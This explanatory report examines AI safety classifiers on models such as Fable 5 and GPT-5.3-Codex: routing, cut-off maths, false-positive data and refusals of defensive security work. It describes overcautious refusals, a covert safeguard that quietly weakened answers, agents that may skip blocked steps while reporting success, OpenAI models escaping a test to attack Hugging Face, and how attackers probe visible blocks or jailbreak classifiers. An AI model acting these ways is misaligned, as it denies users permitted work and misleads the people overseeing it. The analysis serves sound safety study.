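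After a flagged request switches a Fable 5 conversation to Opus, the conversation stays there until the user changes it back. Even then, the next message may trigger another switch because the flagged text is still part of the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flag pauses the conversation. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so it may also block a request that was flagged on Fable 5. techtipsy complains that the older model also tries to prevent him from protecting his service.

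In February, OpenAI's fallback from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 could affect more than one conversation, because the checks applied to accounts. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* said that affected accounts could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by joining trusted access, and that the company planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. At first, only a test version of the command-line program showed notices about rerouting, with other versions due to follow within days. Until then, some developers could have been judging GPT-5.3-Codex by answers from GPT-5.2.

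With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI added an option to retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model. OpenAI reported that the model's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but this figure does not measure how much harmless work they also blocked.

Anthropic does not automatically switch models when a request is flagged in its API, the interface companies use to build products on its models. Unless the customer has set up a fallback, a blocked request returns status code 200, which normally signals success, along with a reason for stopping. Software that checks only the status code could mistake a blocked answer for a complete one.

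OpenAI's API can return an error labelled "cyber_policy". According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, customers with Zero Data Retention, whose content OpenAI does not store, may receive this error for a single suspicious request, even partway through an answer. OpenAI adds these immediate blocks for them, presumably because it has less stored material to review later. The interruption is a nuisance in a chat, but an agent cut off during a repair may leave files partly changed.

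Agents can also stop for a reason unrelated to the user's intentions. Astra has a separate monitor that checks the model's written reasoning and actions for misalignment, which here means acting outside its instructions, for example by deleting data without being asked. After a false alarm, a user of ChatGPT or Codex can sometimes review the action and continue, but OpenAI warns that on the API the task will stop.

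The heaviest penalty is a temporary loss of access to the affected models, which OpenAI may impose if suspicious activity passes a threshold. Customers can attach a "safety identifier", a distinct code for each end user, to their requests so that OpenAI can suspend one user alone, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation. OpenAI mentions a seven-day period and tells customers who need access back sooner to contact support.

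If a software company loses access to the model for a week, its product could break for thousands of customers who did nothing unusual. Security teams are especially exposed because their ordinary material looks suspicious and attacks continue during an appeal. *The safety penalty*, from Talos, the security research group at the networking company Cisco, argues that teams using these models for core monitoring can't risk being blocked, and advises them to track how often they are.

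The charge depends on when the request is blocked. Anthropic does not charge for a cybersecurity request that it blocks before any output. If it blocks the request partway through the output, the customer pays for the input and the text already produced. A fallback answer from a second model costs extra at that model's rates, though Anthropic gives a credit because the second model has to process the conversation again. Anthropic does charge for requests blocked before any output in biology and some other categories, where it says its false positive rates are lowest. This implies that wrongful blocks are more common in cybersecurity and that Anthropic has chosen not to make users pay for them.

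### Hidden and visible safeguards

All these responses eventually let the user know that something happened. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, one of its safeguards worked without notifying the user. It applied to requests about developing the most advanced AI models, such as building the systems used to train them. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model would still answer such requests, but less well and without notice. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page document about the model and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The cybersecurity and biology safeguards were visible from the start.

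Researchers objected within hours that a tool should either do what its user asks or make clear that it won't. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the practice "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would make the safeguard visible and send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

Anthropic also explained its original choice of hidden safeguards in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). The company said that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", which takes time, while hidden ones could be "targeted more narrowly", with very few false positives. The reasoning seems to be that attackers who can see that a request was blocked can keep adjusting it until it succeeds. To withstand this, a developer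 has to block more requests that resemble dangerous ones, including more harmless work. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers.

OpenAI's experience supports the claim that feedback helps attackers. OpenAI showed Astra's outside testers which layer had blocked each attempt, which it says let them probe for weaknesses "far more systematically" than ordinary access would have. Members of the public get less detail, but they still get feedback when a notice tells them the model has switched. Anthropic charges for early blocks in some categories to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

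It is less clear that a visible safeguard has to stay broad. By September, three months after the reversal, Anthropic listed frontier AI development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates, even though users could now see every block. Hiding the safeguard may therefore have mainly shortened development time rather than reduced wrongful blocks.

Hidden limits would be particularly risky in cybersecurity. A developer who receives a deliberately weakened review may release the program believing it is safe, whereas after a visible block they would know that nobody had finished checking the code. Attackers might also discover the weakening by comparing answers from several models, which most honest users would have no reason to do.

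### What a block gives away

A visible block can also help the person it stops. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery". Its *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* notes that guardrails meant to keep models from helping attackers can also "signify issues that defenders can interpret and act on". If a guardrail interrupts a model's review of a large project at only one file, a person should probably look at that file.

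How much a defender learns from a block depends on how often the guardrail also interrupts work on sound code. Suppose that 50 of a project's 1,000 files contain a serious flaw, and that the guardrail blocks work on 60% of the flawed files and 10% of the others. It would block 125 files, 30 of them flawed, so a blocked file would have a 24% chance of containing a flaw, compared with 5% for a file picked at random. The blocks would help the defender decide where to look first, although about three-quarters of them would be false leads. If the guardrail reacted only to the topic, it would mostly block work on files that handle logins or encryption, which a security engineer would have checked anyway.

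An attacker with a stolen copy of the code could use the same hint, noting which files trigger blocks and examining them by hand or with an open-weight model. Early blocks on Fable 5 would cost the attacker nothing, so the main deterrent would be the chance that repeated flags draw attention to the account.

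## Setting the threshold when attackers are rare

A safety classifier scores each request or answer, usually with a higher number for greater apparent danger. The developer chooses a cut-off, and the system blocks whatever scores above it. A lower cut-off catches more attacks but interrupts more harmless work, while a higher one does the opposite. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the developer needs a classifier that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

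### Weighing a missed attack against a wrong block

Suppose the score is a reliable probability, so that 2% of the requests scoring 0.02 really are harmful. Call this probability p. Let H be the cost of letting a harmful request through, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Letting a request through has an expected cost of p·H, because the damage follows only if the request is harmful. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)·B, because the block is a mistake only if the request is harmless. Blocking is cheaper when

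p·H > (1 − p)·B

Adding p·B to both sides gives p·(B + H) > B, so the system should block when

p > B / (B + H)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters.

| Cost of a missed harm, relative to a wrong block | Block when the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times | 9.1% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |
| 10,000 times | 0.01% |

If a developer judges that letting a harmful request through is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the system should block even a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. Among requests right at the cut-off, it blocks about 1,000 harmless ones for each harmful one, and the developer will consider that acceptable.

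Suppose a wrong block wastes ten minutes of a programmer's time, worth $12.50. A ratio of 1,000 then values a missed harmful request at $12,500. One answer seldom decides whether an attack succeeds, but if it raises the chance that a $5 million ransomware attack succeeds by a quarter of a percentage point, the expected damage is also $12,500. H therefore depends on uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what the attacker could already do. When an open-weight model would give the same answer, H is close to zero, and the rule gives little reason to block even a user who is probably malicious.

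B is just as uncertain. Falling back to a weaker model instead of refusing lowers B, and Anthropic argued at Fable 5's launch that an answer from Opus is "a far better experience" than a refusal. When H is much larger than B, halving B roughly halves the cut-off, so a gentler block justifies blocking more people. But people who argue that the guardrails hurt defenders are in effect arguing for a larger B, because a wrong block can leave a security flaw unrepaired. If one wrong block in 100 led to as much damage as a missed attack, B would be at least a hundredth of H, and the cut-off should be no lower than about 1%.

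The rarer attackers are, the lower p is. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is a harmful cybersecurity request and that cybersecurity makes up 5% of all traffic. Then 0.2% of cybersecurity requests are harmful, which is twice the cut-off for a ratio of 1,000, so a developer who knew only the topic of each request would do best to block the whole topic. At a ratio of 100, the topic alone would not be enough reason to block a request. A better classifier that could recognise routine debugging would let those requests through, because their chance of harm is far below 0.2%.

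### Choosing a cut-off without knowing the probabilities

Developers can't easily check whether very low scores are reliable probabilities. To confirm that requests scoring 0.1% are harmful one time in 1,000, they would have to label several thousand of them to find a handful of harmful ones. It is easier to choose an error rate and set the cut-off that produces it on a test set.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by setting each one to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot use, and measuring how many attacks still succeeded. Fixing the refusal rate makes the comparison fair, since any classifier can stop more attacks by refusing more often. For the topical classifier on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI instead fixed recall at 90% or more, which suits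 a first check whose false alarms only lead to another check.

A developer can also use two cut-offs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a system for Google's models in which a probe that needs little computation settles the clear cases, and a classifier that needs more examines the scores in between. Moving the cut-offs further apart sends more traffic to the second classifier, which reduces errors but uses more computation. The researchers also measured false positives separately for short prompts and for long ordinary conversations, and false negatives for attacks spread over several turns. A single overall error rate would not show that a classifier did well on chat but badly on the long sessions typical of programming.

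### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic's low cut-off creates a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks as a precaution. Anthropic made this band much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The cut-off rule supports some widening, because a model that can find and exploit flaws better than nearly all human experts raises H, and falling back to Opus 4.8 lowers B. Timing was another reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the company prioritized the robustness and coverage of its classifiers "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and planned to improve their precision afterwards.

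Anthropic made this argument at more length about biology, where it launched Fable 5 with almost every query blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. People who wanted the model for other work would have lost more from the delay than they lost from a block on biology. The argument is reasonable for a launch, though Anthropic also had a financial interest in releasing the model. It gets weaker the longer the broad block stays in place, because the delay would have ended by then. It is also weaker for cybersecurity than for biology, since programmers can't easily keep security out of their work.

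The margin is also meant to absorb minor jailbreaks. Suppose a disguise makes every request look one-tenth as likely to be harmful as it is. With a cut-off of 5%, the disguise would let through requests with up to a 50% chance of being harmful. With a wider margin, such as a cut-off of 0.1%, it would let through only those with up to a 1% chance. The attacker gets past the classifier in both cases, but with the wider margin, most of what they gain is material the developer blocked only as a precaution.

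Anthropic contrasts these minor jailbreaks with narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. A wide margin does little against a universal jailbreak, because a disguise that hides the most dangerous requests will hide the mild ones too. The margin's protection also depends on how well the classifier ranks requests by danger. If a request that would substantially help an attacker looks routine, it scores near the cut-off, among harmless requests, and a small disguise is enough to get it past the classifier. At the end of June, Anthropic judged that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then was minor.

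According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, the company later chose a wider margin for this model because of its stronger cyber abilities, and its safeguards are more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. The cut-off rule supports a wider margin here, because each missed request does more harm when the model is more capable.

### Why most flags fall on harmless requests

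If harmful requests are rare enough, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier flags will be harmless. Suppose one in 10,000 requests is harmful, so that a million requests include 100 harmful ones and 999,900 harmless ones. A classifier with 90% recall flags 90 of the harmful requests. The table shows the results at two false-positive rates, meaning the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags. All these inputs are illustrative and do not describe any company's traffic.

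| | 1% false-positive rate | 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,999 | 1,000 |
| All flags | 10,089 | 1,090 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 8.3% |

Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful. A classifier that is right about 99% of harmless requests and 90% of harmful ones would flag about 10,000 harmless requests and 90 harmful ones, so only 0.9% of its flags would be correct. Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise that share only to 1.0%. To make half the flags correct at 90% recall, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about one in 11,000 harmless requests.

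The classifier can still be worth using despite its low precision. If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block, catching 90 harmful requests prevents as much harm as 90,000 wrong blocks would do, which far outweighs the 9,999 wrong blocks the classifier makes. If a missed harm is only 100 times as bad, the benefit is equivalent to avoiding 9,000 wrong blocks, and the classifier does slightly more harm than good. People who disagree about H and B can therefore look at the same figures and reach opposite conclusions.

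Low precision also creates work for reviewers. At five minutes a flag, checking the 10,089 flags in the first column would take about 840 hours, while the 1,090 in the second would take about 91. OpenAI lists this "needle-in-a-haystack" problem among the remaining risks of GPT-5.3-Codex.

A two-stage design helps by making harmful requests less rare at the second stage. Suppose a topical classifier passes on 50,000 of the million requests, including 90 of the 100 harmful ones. A reasoning monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would then correctly flag 81 requests and wrongly flag 499, so 14% of its flags would be correct. The two stages together would miss nine more attacks than a single stage with 90% recall. The gain in precision would be smaller in practice, because the harmless requests that reach the monitor are all about security and are the hardest to clear, so a 1%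 false-positive rate is much harder to achieve on them than on general traffic.

### What the published figures measure

OpenAI published unusually specific figures for the reasoning monitor on GPT-5.3-Codex.

| What the monitor judged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

The monitor wrongly flagged about 1.7 prompts for each one it rightly flagged, and about 3.1 answers for each one it rightly flagged. OpenAI states that it favoured high recall over precision, and accepts that the safeguards will sometimes prevent low-risk use.

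OpenAI built the test set to be difficult, so these rates are not the ones users experience. The set included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases between low-risk and high-risk dual use. Cybersecurity experts labelled each example by hand. Recall should be higher on attackers who don't disguise their requests, and it could be lower on jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

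Precision is even harder to carry over, because it depends on how many of the examples are harmful. If a fifth of the test prompts were harmful, the monitor must have wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless ones. With the same error rates, only about 0.5% of its flags would be correct in traffic where one cybersecurity request in 500 was harmful. But most real security questions are easier to classify than OpenAI's borderline cases, so the monitor should wrongly flag far fewer than a third of them. Real precision could therefore be lower than the published figure because attackers are rare, or higher because ordinary questions are easier, and we can't tell from the test results which effect is larger.

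The 90% recall target for the topical classifier is closer to a production figure, since OpenAI measured it on a sample that resembled real traffic. But the sample's labels were synthetic, so the figure partly reflects how well an automated labeller recognises cybersecurity. OpenAI gave no precision for this classifier. Multiplying its 90% by the monitor's 77.8% would not give the recall of the whole system, because the two figures come from different kinds of test.

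Anthropic's September figures are newer but no easier to compare. The Fable 5.1 system card reports that the classifiers reached the maximum score on the company's own set of harmful examples, which covers prohibited uses and high-risk dual use. A perfect score can't show where the classifiers are weak, and it doesn't measure recall against people who adapt their requests after each block.

To test how often its classifiers blocked harmless work, Anthropic took cybersecurity traffic from the older models Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than the classifiers on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. This sample is closer to what programmers do than a set of deliberately hard cases, so it is better evidence about ordinary users. However, the results still depend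 on which sessions the language model classified as defensive, and the sample leaves out anyone who had already taken their security work elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says in one passage that the new safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, and in another that Claude Code users should expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. These claims are not equivalent, because interventions include correct blocks as well as mistakes. Part of the drop also came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. Allowing requests that the old policy meant to block reduces interventions without making the classifier more accurate.

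### How small rates add up over a session

A programmer cares less about the chance that one request fails than about the chance of getting through an afternoon's work. If a classifier wrongly flags a share f of harmless requests, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one interruption in n requests is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At a rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, a session of 100 requests has a 4.9% chance of being interrupted. The right-hand column of the table shows the same calculation for a rate of 1%.

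| Requests in the session | Interrupted at 0.05% per request | Interrupted at 1% per request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 500 | 22% | 99% |

Both columns could describe the same classifier. If 5% of all requests concern cybersecurity and every wrong flag falls on one of them, a false-positive rate of 0.05% across all traffic is 1% across security requests. Someone who writes marketing copy might never see a block, while someone who spends the day on login code would usually see one within 100 requests. Agents make the problem worse because one instruction can lead to hundreds of steps, and the classifiers may check each one.

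Real mistakes are correlated because they cluster in certain projects and because text that triggered one flag can trigger another while it remains in the conversation. For a given average rate of mistakes, clustering means that fewer sessions are interrupted, but the affected ones are interrupted several times.

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions, and that early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. The rate per request would be much lower. A rate of 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.05% of requests if a typical session had 100 requests, or about 0.26% if it had 20.

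The figure includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, so it is not a false-positive rate. It also covers the classifiers for biology and chemistry and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one), so only part of it concerns cybersecurity. It predates the stricter cyber classifier that Anthropic added at the end of June. The later 60% reduction can't simply be applied to it, because that reduction covers only the cyber safeguards' interventions in one product.

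An average over all sessions also doesn't show how unevenly the blocks are distributed. Anthropic's separate safeguard against frontier AI development is an extreme case. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the company's original estimate that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, it would affect roughly 30% of their requests.

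Benchmarks show the same concentration in science. The education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that Fable 5 answered 93.18% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, so the safeguards must have blocked about two questions in five. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, for a combined 22.0%. If the combined figure is a weighted average, the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks, about three times the ceiling that Anthropic gave for ordinary sessions. Neither result isolates cybersecurity, but both suggest that the safeguards intervene much more often than average for people who work in a flagged subject.

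Any such measurement also goes out of date quickly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous test of the model on harmless exam questions, notes that the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers and that the company can retune it without changing the model. A developer who tests Fable 5 on a project may find a different block rate a month later.

Long sessions also make attackers more likely to be flagged. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, a set of tasks that require building exploits for a browser engine, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. A classifier with only a 4% chance of flagging each turn would take about 25 turns on average to raise its first flag, and would almost never miss an attempt that ran to the benchmark's limit of 300 turns. A classifier can therefore catch long attacks even if it is unreliable on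 any single step. However, the model had often worked on an exploit for a couple of dozen turns before the first flag. An attacker who needs only a short answer, or who spreads the work over many brief conversations, gives the classifier far fewer chances.

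## Ordinary software and defensive work that gets blocked

The most detailed figures on refused defensive work come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Researchers at the data company Scale AI gathered 2,390 conversations from the contest, each with one request and one answer, and published their analysis in March 2026 as *Defensive Refusal Bias*. The researchers counted every refusal as a mistake because the contest had authorised all of the work.

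The study covered three models from 2024, which together refused 291 requests, or 12.2%.

| Group of requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 6.6% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |
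| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

"Attack vocabulary" means any of 11 words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". A claim of authorisation is a phrase such as "blue team" (the usual name for the defending side), "authorized" or the name of the competition. System hardening, the task with the highest refusal rate, means closing off settings and services that an intruder could use, and it has little obvious value to an attacker.

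### How reliable the competition figures are

The researchers identified refusals by searching the answers for set phrases. Some of these, such as "I'm unable to", clearly signal a refusal, but the list also includes "potentially malicious". An answer that helped a student look for potentially malicious processes would therefore have counted as a refusal. This mistake seems most likely in answers about malware and hardening, the two tasks with the highest refusal rates.

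Three of the researchers checked the method by labelling 200 answers themselves. The software matched their majority verdict 80% of the time, but it labelled 50% of the answers as refusals, compared with their 35%. The researchers therefore describe their rates as upper bounds. If the software overcounted refusals by the same proportion across the full set, the overall rate would be about 8.5% instead of 12.2%. This correction is rough because the 200 answers evidently contained a much higher share of refusals than the full set.

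Some of the most striking refusal rates also come from few requests. The models refused 291 of 2,390 requests overall, and the published rates are 30.5% for requests with attack vocabulary and 11.2% for the rest. Those figures imply that about 120 requests contained attack vocabulary and that the models refused about 36 of them. The highest rate in the study, 50%, is for requests that had both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation. The percentages imply that there were about ten such requests and that the models refused five.

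Most of the comparisons are observational, since they compare requests that different students happened to write. Students may have used words like "payload" more often when they wanted something riskier, so the models may have been reacting to the task rather than the word. Claims of authorisation have the same problem, because people tend to explain themselves when they know a request looks bad. The researchers also suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that the model may have learned that attackers often pretend to have permission.

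To test the effect of the claim itself, the researchers had a language model rewrite requests to remove the claim but keep the technical content. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is the study's best evidence about cause because it compares two versions of the same request, but the evidence is modest. The sample was so small that the drop amounts to about ten refusals. The researchers also describe the rewritten requests as ones the models had already refused, and a model whose answers vary slightly would accept some of those on a second try even without the rewrite.

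Counting every refusal as a mistake is also debatable. One student asked for a training program that would scan every web application on a network and keep trying default passwords. An intruder could use the same program, so a developer in 2026 would probably classify the request as high-risk dual use and block it on purpose. The 12.2% therefore includes both requests that a model misunderstood and requests that it refused because it couldn't verify who was asking.

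The study shows fairly convincingly that these models refused some legitimate defensive work, and that the refusals were concentrated in requests that sounded like attacks. It gives little idea of how often a current model would refuse such work, because all three models are about two years old and the study measured the models' own refusals, whereas most blocks on Fable 5 come from separate classifiers. It also doesn't establish how much the refusals hurt the students. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its contest score, but the paper reports no result.

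### Words and meanings

The researchers also examined whether the models reacted to particular words or to a request's meaning. They trained classifiers to predict refusals from different kinds of information, then scored each one by its AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen refused request as more likely to be refused than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect prediction scores 1.

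| Information used to predict a refusal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Type of task | 0.569 |
| Attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation | 0.572 |
| Which model received the request | 0.623 |
| All labels from the researchers' automatic keyword rules | 0.669 |
| Embedding of the request | 0.827 |
| Embedding and labels together | 0.842 |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if they share few words. The identity of the model predicted refusals better than the request's attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation did.

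The keyword score can be poor even though attack vocabulary nearly tripled the refusal rate, because the vocabulary was rare. A rule that predicted a refusal whenever one of the 11 words appeared would catch about 36 of the 291 refusals, or 12%. It would also wrongly predict a refusal for about 4% of the answered requests. For a yes-or-no rule, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between those two shares, or 0.54. Adding claims of authorisation could easily raise it to 0.572.

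Nearly nine in ten refusals involved none of the 11 words, which is a better argument against a simple word filter. A filter with a longer list could still explain the refusals, since the researchers chose the 11 words themselves. But they also checked the ten requests closest in meaning to each request. The models had refused 32.7% of those closest to a refused request, compared with 12.3% of those closest to an answered one. The models seem to have avoided whole groups of requests with similar meanings. However, competing teams defended similar systems and may have asked nearly identical questions, which would make the pattern look stronger than it is.

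When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, some users thought its filter reacted to single words. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz wrote in a widely noticed complaint that the model flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reported this complaint and another case that no list of dangerous words could explain. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, found that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of nearly every session on his account, even when he had typed only "hello!" He said no files or code had been loaded at that point.

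A classifier with a wide safety margin can look like a keyword filter to users, because its cut-off may be so low that one word suggesting the topic gets a harmless message blocked. Telling the two apart would require trying the same word in many different contexts. The "hello" case might have been a bug, or the classifier might have reacted to a stored memory or something else attached to the account.

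### Harmless requests that Fable 5 blocked

Most early complaints about Fable 5 concerned biology or cybersecurity. In a test for Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity*, a reporter asked how cancer misinformation spreads online, and the model switched to Opus 4.8 before answering. According to a notice, the safeguards flag messages on "most cybersecurity or biology topics" and may flag safe content. The switch therefore resulted from a deliberately broad block on biology rather than a malfunction.

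The cybersecurity complaints ranged more widely. Claburn found a bug report about Fable 5 refusing to help a user edit a résumé for a job as an application security architect. A résumé in this field naturally mentions penetration tests and vulnerabilities, but improving its wording doesn't help anyone attack a computer. A classifier that judged only the topic would correctly label the résumé as security-related, but blocking it would be a mistake.

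Other blocks affect people who are fixing real flaws. Besides the interrupted one-line fix, techtipsy describes a recurring problem with published exploits. When one appears for software that his product uses, he needs to know whether someone could adapt the code to attack his service, but he says Claude declines to help. In November he finished his repair with an open-weight model, which confirmed the flaw, helped to fix it and checked that the fix worked.

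A more accurate classifier would resolve only the first of his two complaints. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 classifies fixing a known flaw in one's own code as "benign use", so blocking the one-line fix was a mistake by the company's own standard. Adapting a published exploit counts as high-risk dual use, which Anthropic intends to block even for honest users.

None of these reports shows how often wrong blocks happen. People post about a blocked "hello" because it is absurd, but they don't report normal answers. Claburn cites an estimate of 18 to 30 million users worldwide. If one in a thousand of 18 million users hit an absurd block, 18,000 people could report one. The reports are more useful for showing which kinds of error exist, such as a block on a harmless document because of its subject, or one that interrupts a repair. Few testers would think to try "hello", so the reports can also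 reveal errors that a developer's test set might not include.

On June 10, the day after the release, an Anthropic spokesperson told Claburn that the safeguards were too strict and that the company was working to reduce false positives in biology. Anthropic had said in its launch announcement, quoted by Business Insider, that it tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". In its June 30 post about restoring access to Fable 5, the company said it had known that blocking harmless work would frustrate users but had accepted this to make the model's other abilities widely available.

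### Refusals during an attack

A wrong block does the most harm when an intruder is already inside the defender's systems. The best-documented case is from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into its systems through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved between several groups of servers. The attacker later turned out to be a set of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test.

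Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company investigated what the agent had done. The log held more than 17,000 events, too many to read quickly by hand, so the company used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which contained large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code. The company then ran the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

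Hugging Face did not at first name the models that had refused to help, but its longer account, published on July 27, identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes the company as saying they "refused a large part of that work" because of safety guardrails. Opus's refusals matter because Fable 5 falls back to an Opus model, which helps little if that model refuses the same material.

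In the student competition, by contrast, no requests for log analysis were refused, and Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 lists reading logs and responding to incidents as benign. But a student can ask how to search a log without including anything dangerous, while Hugging Face had to submit material from the attack itself. Whether a written policy lists a task as benign may therefore matter less than the text submitted with the request. The more serious the intrusion, the more attack code its logs are likely to contain, and the more likely a classifier is to misclassify the investigation as an attack.

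It is less clear how much the refusals harmed Hugging Face. Security researchers at Cisco Talos say that switching models delayed the company's response, but neither Talos nor the company's disclosure gives the length of the delay. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to recover because running open-weight models is part of its business. A hospital or a small software company might have had nothing to switch to. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a model of their own ready before an incident, but wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

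A breach at one company can also force many others to investigate at the same time. In October, Poireault (2026) reported in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* that a breach of the OpenCode Console, which belongs to a widely used AI programming tool, might have exposed customers' API keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Gemini. An API key works like a password for a company's account with an AI provider. Affected customers would need to replace their keys and look for signs that someone had used them. Much of that is ordinary administration, but a customer who found suspicious activity would soon have the kind of evidence that Hugging Face could not get analysed. Applying for special access at that point and waiting for an answer would take too long.

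### Why agents lose more than people

Someone who gets a refusal in a chat can explain the purpose, leave out the file that caused it, or do the blocked step by hand. An agent working overnight may not be able to do any of these. *Defensive Refusal Bias* warns that the agent might skip the blocked step and report the job as complete, leaving a system exposed while its owner believes it is safe. The paper did not test agents, so this is a prediction, but it follows from how agents work.

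The study's example is an agent that detects an intrusion, analyses the malware and then hardens the system. A single refusal can stop the agent from finishing the job. If a model refused malware analysis 34.3% of the time and hardening 43.8% of the time, and the refusals were independent, it would complete both steps in only 37% of cases (0.657 × 0.562). The study's refusal rates are probably too high and come from older models, so the real success rate should be higher. If each refusal rate were halved, refusals would still stop the agent from finishing about a third of its jobs.

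Agents may also face more refusals because the models tend to treat claims of authority as suspect. A company that builds a security agent usually begins its instructions with the agent's role, for example "you are a security agent authorized to analyze threats". If a model treats that statement as a sign of deception, an accurate description makes refusals more likely. The competition data give this worry some support, but they concern claims that students made in chat messages, and a model might respond differently to a claim in a developer's standing instructions.

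An agent can trigger a block by finding a flaw, because its description of the flaw becomes part of the conversation that the classifiers check. A session that began with a general request to improve a program may therefore look more like vulnerability research the better the agent does. This would explain why techtipsy's agent could find the problem but not repair it, although he does not say which check stopped it.

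It can be hard to recognise that a guardrail has interrupted the work. CloudThat, a cloud training and consulting company, described tests of Site Lens, an automated website assessment tool that ran on Fable 5. The team had chosen that model for the quality of its assessments, but every scan switched to Opus 4.8 shortly after it started, with a warning that looked like a problem with the model's availability. The team had to run controlled tests and examine session records to establish that the cybersecurity classifier had declined the request. An automated site assessment presumably looks much like the first stage of an attack, even when it is harmless.

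Engineers can prevent some of this. They can make an agent stop and report a refusal, save its work before a risky step, or send the blocked step to another model. Cisco Talos proposes a gateway that detects refusals and sends the blocked requests to another model, though it notes that the second model may interpret a request differently. An agent could also reword a blocked request and try again, as a person would. But an agent that tries many wordings until one succeeds behaves like someone looking for a jailbreak, and a developer's account monitoring could flag it as a jailbreak attempt.

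### Whether newer models block less harmless work

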